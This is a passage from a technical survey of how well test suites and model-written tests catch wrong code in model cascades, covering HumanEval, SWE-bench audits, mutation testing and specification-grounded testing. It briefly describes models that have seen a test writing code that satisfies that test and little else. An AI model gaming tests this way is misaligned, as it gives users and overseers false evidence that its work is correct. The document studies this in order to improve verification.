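Stroebl and colleagues speculate that weaker models understand the tasks less well and so write fragile code that passes the tests. That may be true, but the accuracy of accepted solutions falls as p falls, even when a stays the same. This would produce the same pattern even if the weaker models' mistakes were no subtler than those of stronger models.

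The ceiling is less severe for a cascade than it sounds, because only accepted tasks count in the comparison with the strong model. However, the strong model would also do well on most of these tasks.

Stroebl and colleagues also worked out when to stop retrying. A correct program earned one point, an accepted wrong program lost between zero and eight, and a task with no passing program scored nothing. Generating programs carried no penalty. When a wrong program lost four points, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models shown. With that penalty, accepting a program is worthwhile only if it is more than 80% likely to be correct. With a large enough penalty, the best number of attempts was zero.

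Extra attempts do harm even if we ignore the compute they use and each attempt is independent of the ones before it. This happens because easy tasks usually pass on the first attempt, so later attempts go mostly to hard tasks, where a program that passes the tests is more likely to be wrong.

Stroebl and colleagues give a simplified model of this, with values taken from Llama 3.1 8B on HumanEval. In it, 58% of tasks are easy, and an attempt at one is correct 87% of the time. On the remaining 42%, an attempt is correct 13% of the time. The tests accept every correct program and a quarter of the wrong ones. For 1,000 tasks, that gives:

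| Attempt | Easy tasks left | Hard tasks left | Correct programs accepted | Wrong programs accepted | Share of accepted programs that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 580 | 420 | 559 | 110 | 16% |
| 2 | 57 | 274 | 85 | 61 | 42% |
| 3 | 6 | 179 | 28 | 39 | 58% |
| 4 | 1 | 117 | 16 | 25 | 62% |

From the third attempt on, the tests accept more wrong programs than correct ones, so an operator who has measured the accuracy of accepted programs on first attempts cannot assume the same accuracy for retries. If accepting a wrong program does as much harm as accepting a correct one does good, the system should stop after two attempts. If it does twice as much harm, the system should stop after one, and if it does more than about five times as much, the system should not use this model at all.

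The real models varied more than this. False acceptances rose steeply with the number of attempts for Llama 3.1 70B and much more gradually for the Code Llama and Command families. Stroebl and colleagues found no intuitive reason for the difference.

All of these models date from 2024 or earlier, and current cheap models are far better at short Python exercises. Newer models still face a ceiling, because any check that accepts some wrong programs creates one, but its level has to be measured again for them. Audits of larger coding tasks provide a partial answer.

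### What more tests change

HumanEval+ and MBPP+ came from EvalPlus, a 2023 project. According to Wu and colleagues, EvalPlus created new inputs with a language model and by altering existing ones, discarded those that broke a task's stated conditions, and took the expected outputs from a reference solution. AlphaCode's developers had done something similar for contest problems a year earlier, and estimated that generated tests and filtering cut their false positive rate from 62% to 4%.

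Larger test suites also contain errors. Stroebl and colleagues dropped 28 MBPP+ tasks because every program that had passed the original tests failed the added ones. The main cause was a fault in how the suite compared results when the inputs were very large numbers.

Adding tests to a fixed set of programs can lower the pass rate but never raise it. If the added tests are sound, the size of the drop shows how much the shorter suite missed. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) had good reason to trust the tests in *OJBench*. They collected 232 problems from China's national olympiad and an international student contest, along with the organisers' own tests, which averaged about 32 per problem. They removed problems whose tests rejected contestants' correct submissions, and problems that needed a special program to judge several valid outputs. Every model's score fell as they added tests, even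 for o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro, then among the strongest models.

Chambon, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization*, measured both of a test suite's error rates before and after adding tests. They needed reliable tests to train a model to write fast code. They started from contest problems with many human submissions already marked correct or incorrect. A language model wrote small programs that generated new inputs, and the expected outputs came from human solutions. The researchers accepted a set of new tests only if at least two verified solutions agreed on every output.

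Across 257 problems, the added tests cut the mean false acceptance rate from 8.27% to 2.11%. The rate fell on 120 problems and stayed the same on the other 137. The number of problems where more than 5% of wrong submissions passed dropped from 81 to 27. But the share of supposedly correct submissions that passed also fell, from 99.99% to 89.98%.

Three problems show why the second figure is hard to interpret. On one, the added tests eliminated 26 false acceptances and rejected only three "correct" submissions, all of which had real bugs. On another, the new inputs were so large that only 12% of correct submissions finished in time. On the third, an added input broke the problem's rules, and about half the correct submissions failed. These figures are from before Chambon and colleagues removed tests that too many correct submissions failed and dropped problems that still looked unreliable.

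In the earlier 1,000-task example, with p, s1 and s0 unchanged, replacing the original error rates with the new ones yields about 9 more correct programs and sends about 85 more tasks to the strong model. At 10 units per call, each additional correct program costs about 90 units. If the operator could remove the faulty tests and accept nearly all correct programs again, the gain would be 12 programs for about 25 extra calls, or 20 units per additional program. Most of the stricter suite's extra cost therefore comes from rejecting correct programs. The error rates come from human contest submissions and may not hold for programs written by a cheap model.

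### Tests in real repositories

Contest problems and short exercises have a clear specification and a single function to check, but a patch to a large project can fix the reported bug and break something in another file. SWE-bench, a benchmark of real issues from open-source projects, therefore uses two groups of tests. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* explains that one group fails before the developers' own fix and passes after it, so these tests check that a patch removes the bug. The other group passes before and after the fix, so these tests check that existing features still work. SWE-bench Verified is a subset of 500 tasks that people screened for quality.

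SWE-bench's tests come from the developers' original fix for each issue and were written to check that one change. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) points out that the benchmark runs only the test files that the developers modified in that fix. A patch can therefore count as a success even if it breaks something that another test file covers.

Several teams have re-evaluated passing patches against stricter standards. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) wrote stronger tests for all 500 tasks and ran them on patches from the 30 leading systems. It also ran the tests added by UTBoost, an earlier project with the same aim. *SWE-Proof* (Ma, Mikek and colleagues, 2026) replaced tests with formal specifications, which state mathematically what the code must do for every valid input, and looked for inputs on which a patch violated them.

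| Stricter standard | Patches that had passed | Share found wrong |
|---|---|---|
| All of the project's existing tests | 877 from three systems | 8% |
| UTBoost's added tests | 11,041 from 30 systems | 1% |
| Added tests of Yu and colleagues | 11,041 from 30 systems | 20% |
| Formal specifications of Ma and colleagues | Patches by Claude Opus 4.8 | About 25% |

The range from 1% to 25% depends mainly on how thoroughly each team searched for errors. UTBoost's tests caught errors in 10 of the 500 tasks, and Yu and colleagues' tests caught them in 251. The leading system's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, moving it from first place to fifth.

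In one Django task, the program had to pass a database password to another program through a setting that accepts only text. The original test used a text password, so 25 patches that omitted the conversion to text passed it, though they would have failed on a password stored as a number. Yu and colleagues attributed 47 of 100 rejected patches to faulty logic, 35 to incomplete fixes that handled the main case but missed others, and only 14 to narrower errors, such as wrong types or boundaries.

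The stricter standards can be wrong too. Yu and colleagues inspected the tests they had added and found that those for 53 tasks required some detail of the developers' own fix, such as the exact wording of an error message. They corrected these tests before arriving at the 20%. If they had left the 53 tasks out instead, they would have rejected 15%. Ma and colleagues had AI agents write their specifications and other AI agents look for flaws in them, but no such process can guarantee that a specification matches what the person reporting the bug wanted.

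Wu and colleagues, whose comparison is in the first row, also ran each patch and the developers' fix on the same generated inputs and looked for differences. They found that 260 of the 877 patches behaved differently from the fix. When people inspected 77 of these, they judged 22 incorrect and 4 correct, and could not decide about the other 51. For many real issues, nobody has written down what should happen on the disputed input.

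OpenAI has reported the opposite fault. Its engineers reviewed 138 tasks on which a model's results had been inconsistent, and found tests that required a particular implementation or something the issue never mentioned. *Separating signal from noise* attributes this to the same cause, which is that developers write such tests "to validate a specific change" and not as a general standard.

### Newer models and the same tests

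The results of Yu and colleagues also provide a partial check of Stroebl's finding on newer models. They report scores before and after strengthening the tests for 29 models that all used the same simple agent software, from Llama 4 Scout, which originally solved 8%, to Claude 4.5 Opus, which solved 74%. The new tests rejected about 22% of the patches that had passed for the four strongest models, compared with an average of 27% for the other 25 models. Weaker models' passing patches were again less reliable, but the difference was small.

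The trend is probably flatter in part because each model had a single attempt at each issue, so a weak model's few passes came mostly from easy issues. In the study by Stroebl and colleagues, weak models could retry until they passed hard tasks too.

The false acceptance rate, a, shows a much stronger trend in the other direction. Suppose that the strengthened tests are right and that the original ones rejected no correct patches. Llama 4 Scout then produced wrong patches for 94.4% of the issues. Its wrong patches passed the original tests on 2.4% of all issues, so a was about 2.5%. Claude 4.5 Opus, on the same tests, produced wrong patches for 42% of the issues, and these passed on 16.4% of all issues, so a was 39%. A weak model's wrong patches probably fail outright in most cases, while a larger share of a strong model's are nearly right. *Variation in Verification* found the same pattern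 with language models as verifiers. An operator who measured a with an old, cheap model and then upgraded to a better one could underestimate the new rate by a large factor.

A cascade in real use is also likely to have a weaker check than SWE-bench does. SWE-bench has tests that fail before the fix and pass after it, but only because developers had already solved the issue. For a new issue, the project normally has only its existing tests, which can show that the patch broke nothing they cover. Someone has to write a new test to check that the patch fixed the bug.

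### What maintainers reject

Maintainers, who decide what enters a project's code, apply a broader standard than any test suite. For *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, hired four maintainers from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified. They reviewed 296 patches by five models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, without knowing who or what had written them. Of these patches, 265 had passed the benchmark's tests.

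The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had already accepted. They approved only 68% of these, so METR expressed every model's result as a share of that figure. Even after this adjustment, the share of the models' patches that maintainers would have merged was 24 percentage points below the share that passed the tests. Maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the passing patches.

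That half is not a false acceptance rate, because it includes patches rejected only for poor code quality. The maintainers could reject a patch because it did not fix the issue, because it broke other code, or because the code was poor, for instance too long or out of keeping with the project's conventions. The first two are wrong behaviour, which a better test could in principle catch. Poor quality makes code harder to maintain, but no input makes it fail, so such a program is correct in the terms used here. All three reasons appear among the rejections, and their proportions varied by model. Compared with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4 had fewer patches that failed the tests and more that passed but were rejected only for their quality. GPT-5 was noticeably weaker on quality than the Anthropic models.

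Poor style and wrong behaviour overlap, however. On HumanEval, Stroebl and colleagues measured how well programs followed instructions on naming, line length and comments. For every model, programs that passed the original tests but failed the larger suite did worse on all three than correct programs. Poor style may therefore be a weak warning sign of wrong behaviour.

The maintainers who reviewed patches for METR worked without the automatic checks that a project normally runs, and the models could not revise their patches in response to comments, whereas a human contributor could. METR does not conclude that the models were incapable of writing acceptable patches. But a cascade does not revise accepted patches either, so METR's setup is fairly close to how a cascade would operate. The maintainers seldom disagreed when the tests rejected a patch. They reviewed 31 rejected patches for 27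 issues and found a valid patch for only one issue.

Human reviewers are not fully reliable either. Wu and colleagues cite a study in which 35 professional developers reviewed 189 patches, with five independent judgements per patch. All five judgements agreed for 118 of the patches.

### Making a suite harder to fool

Programs in the audits failed on empty lists, decimals, very large inputs and values of an unexpected type, which suggests adding these edge cases first. A time limit based on a trusted solution's running time catches slow code. A trusted solution can also supply the expected output for any number of new inputs, though checking that several trusted solutions agree is safer than relying on one.

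Before relying on new tests, the operator should run them on programs already known to be correct or incorrect. *CodeContests+* (2025) does this for contest problems, using up to 100 correct and 100 incorrect submissions per problem. The share of correct submissions that pass gives b, and the share of incorrect submissions that pass gives a. A test that many correct programs fail is probably faulty, and removing it may cost less than the escalations it causes.

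Some tests should be hidden from the model, because once it has seen a test, or an error message from it, it can write code that satisfies that test and little else. In one experiment that Wu and colleagues describe, researchers showed models the benchmark's tests for a bug while the models were repairing it. Some of the patches passed these tests but failed the withheld tests of existing features. An operator can let the model use one part of the test suite while it works, then accept or reject its code using another part, without ever showing the model those tests or their results. The withheld tests still become somewhat less independent if the system makes many attempts and keeps the first that passes, because it is then selecting for programs that pass them.

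Mutation testing shows which bugs a test suite would miss. The tester plants a small bug in a program believed to be correct and runs the tests. The suite catches the bug if any test fails. If they all pass, the tester has found a wrong program that the suite would accept, and can write a test that rejects it. In `get_positive`, the two examples catch a change from `item > 0` to `item >= 0` but not a change from `item` to `int(item)`, so the suite needs a test with decimals.

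Mutation testing dates from the 1970s. Its traditional tools make mechanical changes, such as replacing a plus sign with a minus, so they would be unlikely to insert `int`. Yu and colleagues instead asked a language model for plausible but wrong versions of each fix. In one task, a program had to recognise the word "NO" in any mixture of upper and lower case. The wrong version accepted only "NO" and "no", but it passed every existing test because none of them used "No".

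They also measured how much each step contributed:

| Tests added by Yu and colleagues | Tasks in which they caught a wrong patch | Average fall in score |
|---|---|---|
| First set of generated tests | 190 | 10.3 points |
| Plus tests for lines not yet executed | 198 | 11.3 points |
| Plus tests aimed at planted bugs | 251 | 14.6 points |

Covering more lines helped little, but the planted bugs exposed errors in another 53 tasks. The whole process cost about $2.50 per task with GPT-5. That expense is easier to justify for code that a cascade will change repeatedly than for a single request.

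Some planted changes do not alter the program's behaviour, so a test that rejects one of them would reject correct code. Yu and colleagues had three language models vote on whether each change was a real bug, and the vote matched human judgement in 98 of 100 sampled cases.

Mutation testing also needs a correct program to start from, which a cascade does not have for a task nobody has solved. An operator can still apply it to a project's existing code before the cascade begins work. The strengthened tests will then protect existing features, but someone still has to write tests for the new behaviour.

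## Checking code with tests written by a model

A language model that writes tests for its own program has to derive the expected outputs from the same description it used to write the program. If it interprets the description incorrectly, the same mistake can end up in both the program and the tests.

A model that counts zero as positive might write `item >= 0` in `get_positive` and then write this test:

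```python
assert get_positive([0, 4]) == [0, 4]
```

An assert line raises an error if the stated equality is false. Here the wrong program passes and a correct one fails. The prompt for this task includes an example with a zero, which makes the misreading unlikely, but many requests include no examples.

Model-written tests are still attractive for a cascade because new requests rarely come with tests, and a model can write some for almost any request.

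### Looking for agreement

CodeT (2022) tries to compensate for unreliable tests by looking for agreement. The model writes many programs and many tests for one task, and the system runs every program on every test, then groups the programs that pass exactly the same tests. *A Theoretical Analysis of Test-Driven Code Generation* (Menet, Hersche and colleagues, 2026) describes each group's score as the product of two estimates of correctness, one based on how many programs are in the group and the other on how many tests they pass.

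Suppose a model writes five programs and six tests. Three programs pass the same four tests, so CodeT gives their group a score of 3 × 4 = 12. The fourth program passes five tests, but no other program has the same results, so it scores 5. The fifth passes two and scores 2. CodeT chooses a program from the group of three, whereas counting passed tests would choose the fourth program.

The reasoning is that wrong programs tend to be wrong in different ways, so several programs and tests that agree are probably right. This fails when a model repeats the same mistake. For example, three programs that wrongly keep the zero and the tests that expect it also form a large group.

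CodeT is only a ranker, so a cascade that uses its score also needs a threshold for escalation.

### A cascade that tests itself

Chen and colleagues adapted CodeT's score for this purpose in their 2024 cascade, which works as follows:

1. The smallest model writes k programs and k tests. Each test has up to l assert lines.
2. The system pools the assert lines, N in total, and runs every program on all of them.
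3. For each program, the system counts the lines it passes. Among those lines, it finds the one that the most programs pass and counts those programs. The program's score is the product of the two counts.
4. The highest possible score is k × N. If the best program scores at least θ × k × N, the cascade returns it. Otherwise the next larger model starts again from step 1.

The threshold θ lies between 0 and 1 and is the same for every model in the cascade.

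Chen and colleagues illustrate this with question 57 of MBPP, "Find Max Num", using three WizardCoder-Python models with 7, 13 and 34 billion parameters and θ = 0.5. The 7B model writes three programs and three two-line tests, which gives 18 pairs of a program and a test line. No pair passes, and the threshold is 9, so the cascade escalates to the 13B model. That model writes one program and one two-line test. Both pairs pass, and the threshold is 1, so the cascade returns the program without calling the 34B model.

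The evidence for accepting that program is weak. The program passed two test lines written by the same model, and at θ = 0.5 passing one would have been enough.

To choose k, l and θ, Chen and colleagues ran every valid combination on 30% of the tasks in each benchmark. They kept the combinations that no other combination beat on both cost and accuracy, then measured those on the remaining 70%.

The cascades saved 26% on average compared with a single model that also tested its own programs and had randomly chosen settings. For each cascade, Chen and colleagues calculated this baseline by averaging the cost of all such single-model plans whose accuracy was within one percentage point of the cascade's. The paper's eight individual results average 24.4%, however.

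An operator could use the same trial tasks to choose a good single-model plan instead of a random one. The cascade's advantage over those plans was smaller for two of the three model families, and the paper gives no percentage for it. The largest saving, 70%, is a poor guide to what a cascade of current models would save, because it came from the CodeGen family on HumanEval, where even the largest model solved only 30.5% of the tasks at the first attempt.

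### Choosing the threshold

Raising θ always raised the cost, because more tasks reached the larger models, but it did not always raise accuracy. In one setting on HumanEval, accuracy peaked at 76.7% with θ = 0.8. The two smaller models wrote five and three programs per task and tested them, while the largest wrote a single program without tests. At θ = 1, the cascade rejected more of the smaller models' correct programs and replaced them with untested programs from the largest model, which solved 72.6% of the tasks. False rejections usually reduce accuracy only slightly, but here s1, the strong model's accuracy on tasks the cheap model had solved, was probably well below 1.

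In most settings the best θ was 0.9 or 1.0, which Chen and colleagues take to mean that the generated tests were accurate. They also found more errors in the third and fourth lines of a test than in the first two. The prompts of HumanEval and APPS, another benchmark they used, contain example inputs and outputs, and the models could copy these into the first lines. A copied example is a test written by a person, so the models deserve only part of the credit for the accurate tests. On MBPP, which has no such examples, the weaker families did best with a lower θ because their tests more often failed correct programs.

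In one case, the WizardCoder-V1.0 family on introductory APPS problems, the cascade cost 1.6% more than the random baseline. The smallest model solved only 3.9% of these problems, so most calls to it were wasted, and wrong programs also passed its faulty tests. Chen and colleagues recommend leaving out models with accuracy below 10%.

### How a wrong program gets full marks

Chen and colleagues report cost and final accuracy but no false acceptance rate. We cannot work out the rate from those figures, because a check that accepts more wrong programs can produce the same final accuracy as one that rejects more correct ones. However, the score itself gives reasons to expect false acceptances.

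The second count in the score, the number of programs that pass the most popular line, is meant to measure the quality of the tests. Chen and colleagues reason that a line is more trustworthy if several programs pass it. But the line that most programs pass is often the easiest. Almost any version of `get_positive` passes this one:

```python
assert get_positive([]) == []
```

When all k programs pass a line like this, the second count is k for each of them, so the score depends only on the share of lines a program passes. Even θ = 1 then requires only that the best program pass every line.

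A misreading of the task does more harm when the programs and tests share it. Suppose a model writes three programs and six assert lines for `get_positive`. Two programs wrongly keep zeros, and one is correct. One assert line expects a zero in the output, so the correct program fails it. The other five contain no zeros, so they can't detect the error in the other two programs.

| Program | Lines passed | Programs that pass the most popular line | Score out of 18 |
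|---|---|---|---|
| Either program that keeps zeros | 6 | 3 | 18 |
| Correct program | 5 | 3 | 15 |

The cascade returns a wrong program that has a perfect score. At θ = 0.9 the threshold is 16.2, so the cascade would have rejected the correct program even if it had been the best available. If no line had contained a zero, all three programs would have scored 18 and the tests could not have distinguished between them.

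### Telling the tester the rules

Haeri and Ghelichi (2026), in *Specification Grounding Drives Test Effectiveness for LLM Code*, investigated whether model-written tests help because any additional test may catch a bug or because they are based on a specification, a statement of what the code should do.

The study used 26 small Python tasks. In each, a code model wrote a function from a short prose request. In 18 tasks, the request left out some edge cases. One asked for `clamp`, which limits a number to a range between `lo` and `hi`. The specification also required an error if `lo` was greater than `hi`, but the request did not mention this. The models typically wrote `max(lo, min(x, hi))`, which returns a number even in that case. In the other eight tasks, the algorithm was the difficult part.

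A second model, the tester, then wrote tests without seeing the program. Its prompt differed by one line between the two main conditions. In the first, it received the specification as a list of rules and wrote one test per rule. In the second, it received only the request and a reminder to test invalid inputs, errors and boundary values. Both conditions used the same number of tests. The code model then repaired its program using the failed tests, and the result was judged on a handwritten test suite that no model had seen and that covered more than the rules did.

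On the eight core tasks, all the programs were correct after repair when the tester had the rules, compared with 62% when it had only the reminder. The gain of 38 percentage points was the same for three sizes of Claude model, even though programs in the reminder condition could go through two rounds of repair instead of one. Across all 18 tasks with missing edge cases, the average gain was 31 points, with the rules helping on nine tasks and making no difference on the other nine.

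A cascade's check has to catch wrong programs whether or not anyone repairs them. In the main comparison, two Claude models wrote 48 programs for the core tasks, and 30 were wrong. Haeri and Ghelichi tried several other prompts on the same programs:

| What the tester received | Wrong programs caught | False acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|
| The request | 0 of 30 | 100% |
| The request, with an instruction to plan one test per behaviour | 2 of 30 | 93% |
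| The request, with twice as many tests to write | 3 of 30 | 90% |
| The request, with a reminder about edge cases | 18 of 30 | 40% |
| The request and the specification as a paragraph | 27 of 30 | 10% |
| The request and the specification as a list of rules | 30 of 30 | 0% |

Giving the tester the specification helped greatly, even when it was written as ordinary prose, while planning and extra tests barely helped. The three faulty programs that the tester missed with the prose version were all for one task, splitting a sum of money. The tester had the relevant rule but did not write a test that exposed the bug. Writing one test per rule made such misses less likely.

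More tests also failed to make up for missing information in a separate set of six tasks based on published standards, such as the format of internet addresses. When a model wrote tests without being given the rules, two test suites together caught 15 of 29 wrong programs, and eight suites caught the same 15. The other 14 were in a blind spot, meaning a kind of error that a check accepts however often it is repeated. A single suite based on the rules caught all 29.

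Haeri and Ghelichi argue that the rules did not simply give the tester the answers, because the hidden suite was broader than the rules and, on four tasks held back for a later trial, tests based on the rules caught only nine of 12 wrong programs. One rule required a chunk size of at least 1. The tester tried 0, which already caused an error, and missed a program that failed only on negative sizes. Having the rules therefore did not guarantee success, but much of the gain still came from information that the code model never received. An operator who has such rules should also put them in the code model's prompt, which may prevent many of these errors before any test runs.

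The size of the gain is also uncertain, because it varied widely between testers and even between runs of the same one. When Haeri and Ghelichi repeated part of the experiment through a different service, the same tester model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, caught all 30 wrong programs with only the reminder. Five other testers caught between 50% and 93% with the reminder, and between 93% and 100% with the rules. The rules never reduced the number of wrong programs caught.

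### When the tester has to guess

When a model lacks information about how a function should handle an edge case, the tests it writes may omit that case, so they can accept a wrong program. The model may also guess the expected result incorrectly, so the tests can reject a correct program.

Haeri and Ghelichi measured false rejections on three tasks outside the core set. Tests from the reminder condition rejected correct code in 33% of checks, compared with 0% for tests based on the rules. In one task, which was to convert a positive integer into an Excel column name, three test suites required an error for an input of 0, but the reference solution returned an empty string.

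The difference was larger when real software defined the correct behaviour. In one experiment, models rewrote functions from Python's standard library using incomplete descriptions, and a program counted as correct if it behaved like the real function. Tests from the reminder condition rejected correct programs 68% of the time, while tests based on the library's documented rules rejected none.

A tester that sees the program can easily fill in missing information by copying the program's behaviour. When Haeri and Ghelichi added the code to the prompt, testers with only the reminder caught none of the 24 wrong programs, down from seven, while testers with the rules still caught all 24. A cascade that generates its own tests should therefore keep the candidate program out of the tester's prompt.

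### What it means to pass every test

A cascade accepts a program when its test score is high. To measure how well this works, Haeri and Ghelichi used the share of tests a program passed as a confidence score. They ranked the programs by this score, accepted them from the top down, and tracked the share of accepted programs that were wrong. The area under the resulting risk-coverage curve is roughly the average error rate over all acceptance levels, so a smaller area is better.

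It was 0.257 for tests based on the rules and 0.577 for tests based on the request alone. A system using the rules-based tests could accept about 35% of the programs almost without error. Haeri and Ghelichi describe passing every test as close to a coin flip when the tests are based only on the request.

That comparison used the weaker baseline, without the reminder about edge cases. The counts on the core tasks suggest that tests written with the reminder would perform somewhere between the two. On those tasks, they accepted 12 of the 30 wrong programs. If they also accepted all 18 correct ones, 60% of the accepted programs were correct, compared with 38% before any testing.

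The rules did not help on tasks with clear specifications. All 45 valid submissions for the eight algorithmic tasks were correct, so there were no errors for the tests to catch. Haeri and Ghelichi then tried 24 HumanEval problems with five models, each testing its own code. Of the 360 programs, 22 were wrong. Tests based on the rules caught 13 of them, and tests written with the reminder caught 14. They conclude that rules help with requirements missing from the request but do little for ordinary logic errors.

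From the same figures, the false acceptance rate for recent models that test their own code was roughly 41% with the rules and 36% with the reminder. Both kinds of test also rejected 38 of 202 correct programs by the Claude models, or 19%. If the rates for the rules held for all five models, the share of correct programs would rise from 94% before testing to about 97% among accepted programs. The cascade would escalate about 21% of tasks, and the cheap model's program would already have been correct in more than four out of five of those. These rates are imprecise because there were only 22 wrong programs.

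### What large numbers of generated tests contain

Menet and colleagues examined 261,566 tests that Qwen3-235B wrote for three Python benchmarks. Only 166, or 0.06%, contained the empty check `assert True`. Another 7.2% contained no assertion, so they could fail only if the program crashed. More than 90% therefore compared the program's behaviour with some expectation.

The average test failed 37% of the programs, and most tests fell into two clusters, one that most programs passed and another that most failed. These failure rates are weak evidence of whether the tests' expected outputs were right. Menet and colleagues suggest that the second cluster contains tests of edge cases, but it could equally contain tests with wrong expected outputs, since most programs would fail those too.

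The share of passing results that belong to correct programs is a more useful figure, and it corresponds to accepted-set accuracy. Menet and colleagues measured it in a ten-round experiment where the model wrote tests and a program, ran them, and used the results to try again. They repeated the experiment with the benchmarks' hidden tests in place of the model's own.

| Benchmark | Correct in round 1 | Passing results that were correct, round 1 | Correct in round 10, own tests | Correct in round 10, hidden tests |
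|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigCodeBench-Hard | 33% | 41% | 33% | 64% |
| Qiskit tasks | 53% | 73% | 56% | 72% |
| LeetCode | 25% | 74% | 72% | 72% |

On LeetCode, the model's own tests were as useful as the hidden ones. Menet and colleagues attribute this to the prompts, which usually contain example inputs and outputs. BigCodeBench-Hard, whose tasks combine several software libraries, does not provide such examples. Passing the model's own tests on that benchmark was only weak evidence that a program was correct, and ten rounds of testing brought no improvement. The last column shows that the model could write many more correct programs, but its tests did not help it find them.

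A model can be good at writing code but bad at writing tests. GPT-OSS-120B solved 69% of the LeetCode problems on the first attempt, compared with 19% for Qwen3-235B, but Menet and colleagues found that its tests were much worse. They failed so many correct programs that the model appeared much less accurate than it was. Operators should therefore not choose a model to write tests based on its coding score.

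CodeT's use of agreement between programs may also matter less than it once did. With GPT-OSS-120B on the Qiskit tasks, CodeT selected a correct program from ten candidates 51.3% of the time, compared with 54.1% for choosing the program that passed the largest share of tests and 42.0% for choosing at random. Running every program on every test is slow. On an extended version of the Qiskit tasks, it took 21.5 hours on one machine, compared with 12.7 hours to generate all the programs and tests.

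### Small models as testers

Galanti, Susskind and Malach (2026) asked in *Fewer Bits, More Tries* whether a small model given many attempts could replace a large model given one attempt. Some of their models were quantized, storing each parameter in fewer bits to save memory. When no other tests were available, the small model wrote its own, and the system used CodeT to choose a program.

On BigCodeBench, a quantized 7B model solved 46.3% of tasks in one attempt. With 50 attempts per task, it solved 53.5% when the system chose a program using tests the model had written, and 67.9% when the system chose using some of the benchmark's tests. At least one of the 50 programs was correct for 76.4% of tasks, so the model often wrote a correct program that its own tests failed to identify.

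Galanti and colleagues traced much of this loss to the tests. Correct and wrong programs often passed and failed exactly the same tests, so no scoring rule that used only those results could tell them apart. In a larger trial with 500 attempts per task, the best possible use of the results would have raised CodeT's accuracy by 4.3 to 7.7 points, depending on the benchmark. That would still have been 5.4 to 18.6 points below an oracle's accuracy with the same programs.

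The gap between CodeT's accuracy and an oracle's was smaller for larger models. On BigCodeBench, with 50 attempts, it was 25.9 points for a 3B model and 12.8 points for a 32B model. The share of tasks with at least one correct program hardly changed with model size. Better tests may explain part of the smaller gap, but a larger model also writes more correct programs per task, which makes a correct one easier to pick.

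This is a problem for a cascade, which relies on a check because its first model is cheap and error-prone. Haeri and Ghelichi found a similar limit when they varied the model that wrote the tests. Even when given the full list of rules, GPT-4o-mini wrote tests that rejected correct programs 67% of the time, while GPT-5.5's tests rejected none.

A small model may also fail to write usable tests. Galanti and colleagues compared versions of a 27B model on HumanEval+. The full version wrote usable tests for 93% of the tasks, but a version with one bit per parameter did so for only 71%. When there were no usable tests, their system chose the program to which the model had assigned the highest probability. A cascade could escalate the task instead, since it has no test results to justify accepting a program.

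A better tester makes the check more expensive. Haeri and Ghelichi estimate that writing, testing and repairing programs with Claude Sonnet 4.6 cost $6.84 per 1,000 tasks, more than twice the $3.07 for a single call per task to the larger Claude Opus 4.8. The tested programs were 100% accurate on the core tasks, compared with 54% for the single calls. But this kind of check saves money only when the strong model costs many times as much as the tester.

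### When generated checks reject correct code

Chen and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that models are better at verifying answers than at producing them. In *VerifierBench*, Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested a harder form of verification by asking AI agents to write a complete checking program for a task from its instructions and software environment. The program had to accept every valid solution, including ones the agent had not thought of. The benchmark has 222 tasks, 47 of them bug fixes in real code projects, and 4,993 hidden solutions labelled valid or invalid.

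The 19 models rejected between 79.2% and 96.3% of invalid solutions but accepted only 21.1% to 70.2% of valid ones. The best model overall, GPT-6 Astra, rejected 94.6% of invalid solutions and accepted 67.4% of valid ones. On the code tasks, the models accepted 40.2% of valid solutions on average.

GPT-6 Astra's rates correspond to b = 0.674 and a = 0.054. In the earlier 1,000-task example, a cascade with this check would solve 779 tasks, slightly more than the strong model's 770, and make 574 calls to the strong model. It would accept 426 of the cheap model's programs, so it would save money only if the cheap call and the check together cost less than 43% of a strong call. An agent that explores a project and tests its own checking program could easily cost more than that. The rates cover all task types and include invalid solutions that the researchers constructed, so they may differ for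 the mistakes a cheap model actually makes.

Most false rejections came from checks that rejected every solution to a task (between 88% and 96% in records from nine of the models). In a cascade, such checks would send every affected task to the strong model. A check that always returns "fail" rejects every invalid solution, so a high rejection rate alone is poor evidence that a check is good.

Yin and colleagues read some of the faulty checks and found requirements that were not in the task. Two checks for a bug in Matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts, rejected any change to a certain folder, although a valid fix could change that folder. Each check rejected all four valid solutions.

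The agents tested their checks, but their tests missed these faults. Some agents tried only solutions that already met the unnecessary requirement. For example, in a task from Django, a web framework, one agent's check forbade changes to files that a valid fix could modify, but the agent tested the check with a solution that changed only a different file. Other agents submitted a check without seeing a valid solution pass it. Increasing the models' reasoning effort barely changed the overall scores.

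Accepting programs that fail some tests can recover correct ones, but it is risky when the tests are weak. In *Verification Limits Code LLM Training*, Gureja, Tommasone and colleagues (2025) used generated tests to select examples for training a code model. Accepting programs that passed 70% of the tests improved the trained model when the tests were thorough and harmed it when they were simple. Requiring programs to pass two tests instead of one helped, but requiring three or four removed more of the hard problems and made the trained model worse. Training can tolerate some wrong programs, but a cascade delivers them to users, so it has even more reason to avoid a low threshold with weak tests.

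### Where the rules come from

Even if a specification makes the tests reliable, someone has to write it. Haeri and Ghelichi asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 to derive rules from the request alone, then used those rules to write tests. The tests caught 47% of the wrong programs and rejected no correct ones. For `clamp`, the model wrote a harmless rule for `lo` equal to `hi` but missed the case where `lo` is greater than `hi`.

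When the prompt asked for tests focused on errors and boundaries, the tests caught every wrong program but rejected 33% of the correct ones. The model had invented requirements, such as a rule that a Roman numeral converter must reject lower-case letters. A model can thus list edge cases fairly well but cannot determine which behaviour the user wants.

A person who knows the software can correct and complete the model's rules with little writing. Haeri and Ghelichi estimate that the model's first set of rules for the eight core tasks needed only five additions or corrections, all for errors and boundary cases. Rules for such cases are also worth writing first. Given one rule per task, the tester caught 70% of the wrong programs when the rule described an error or boundary case, but none when it described ordinary use.

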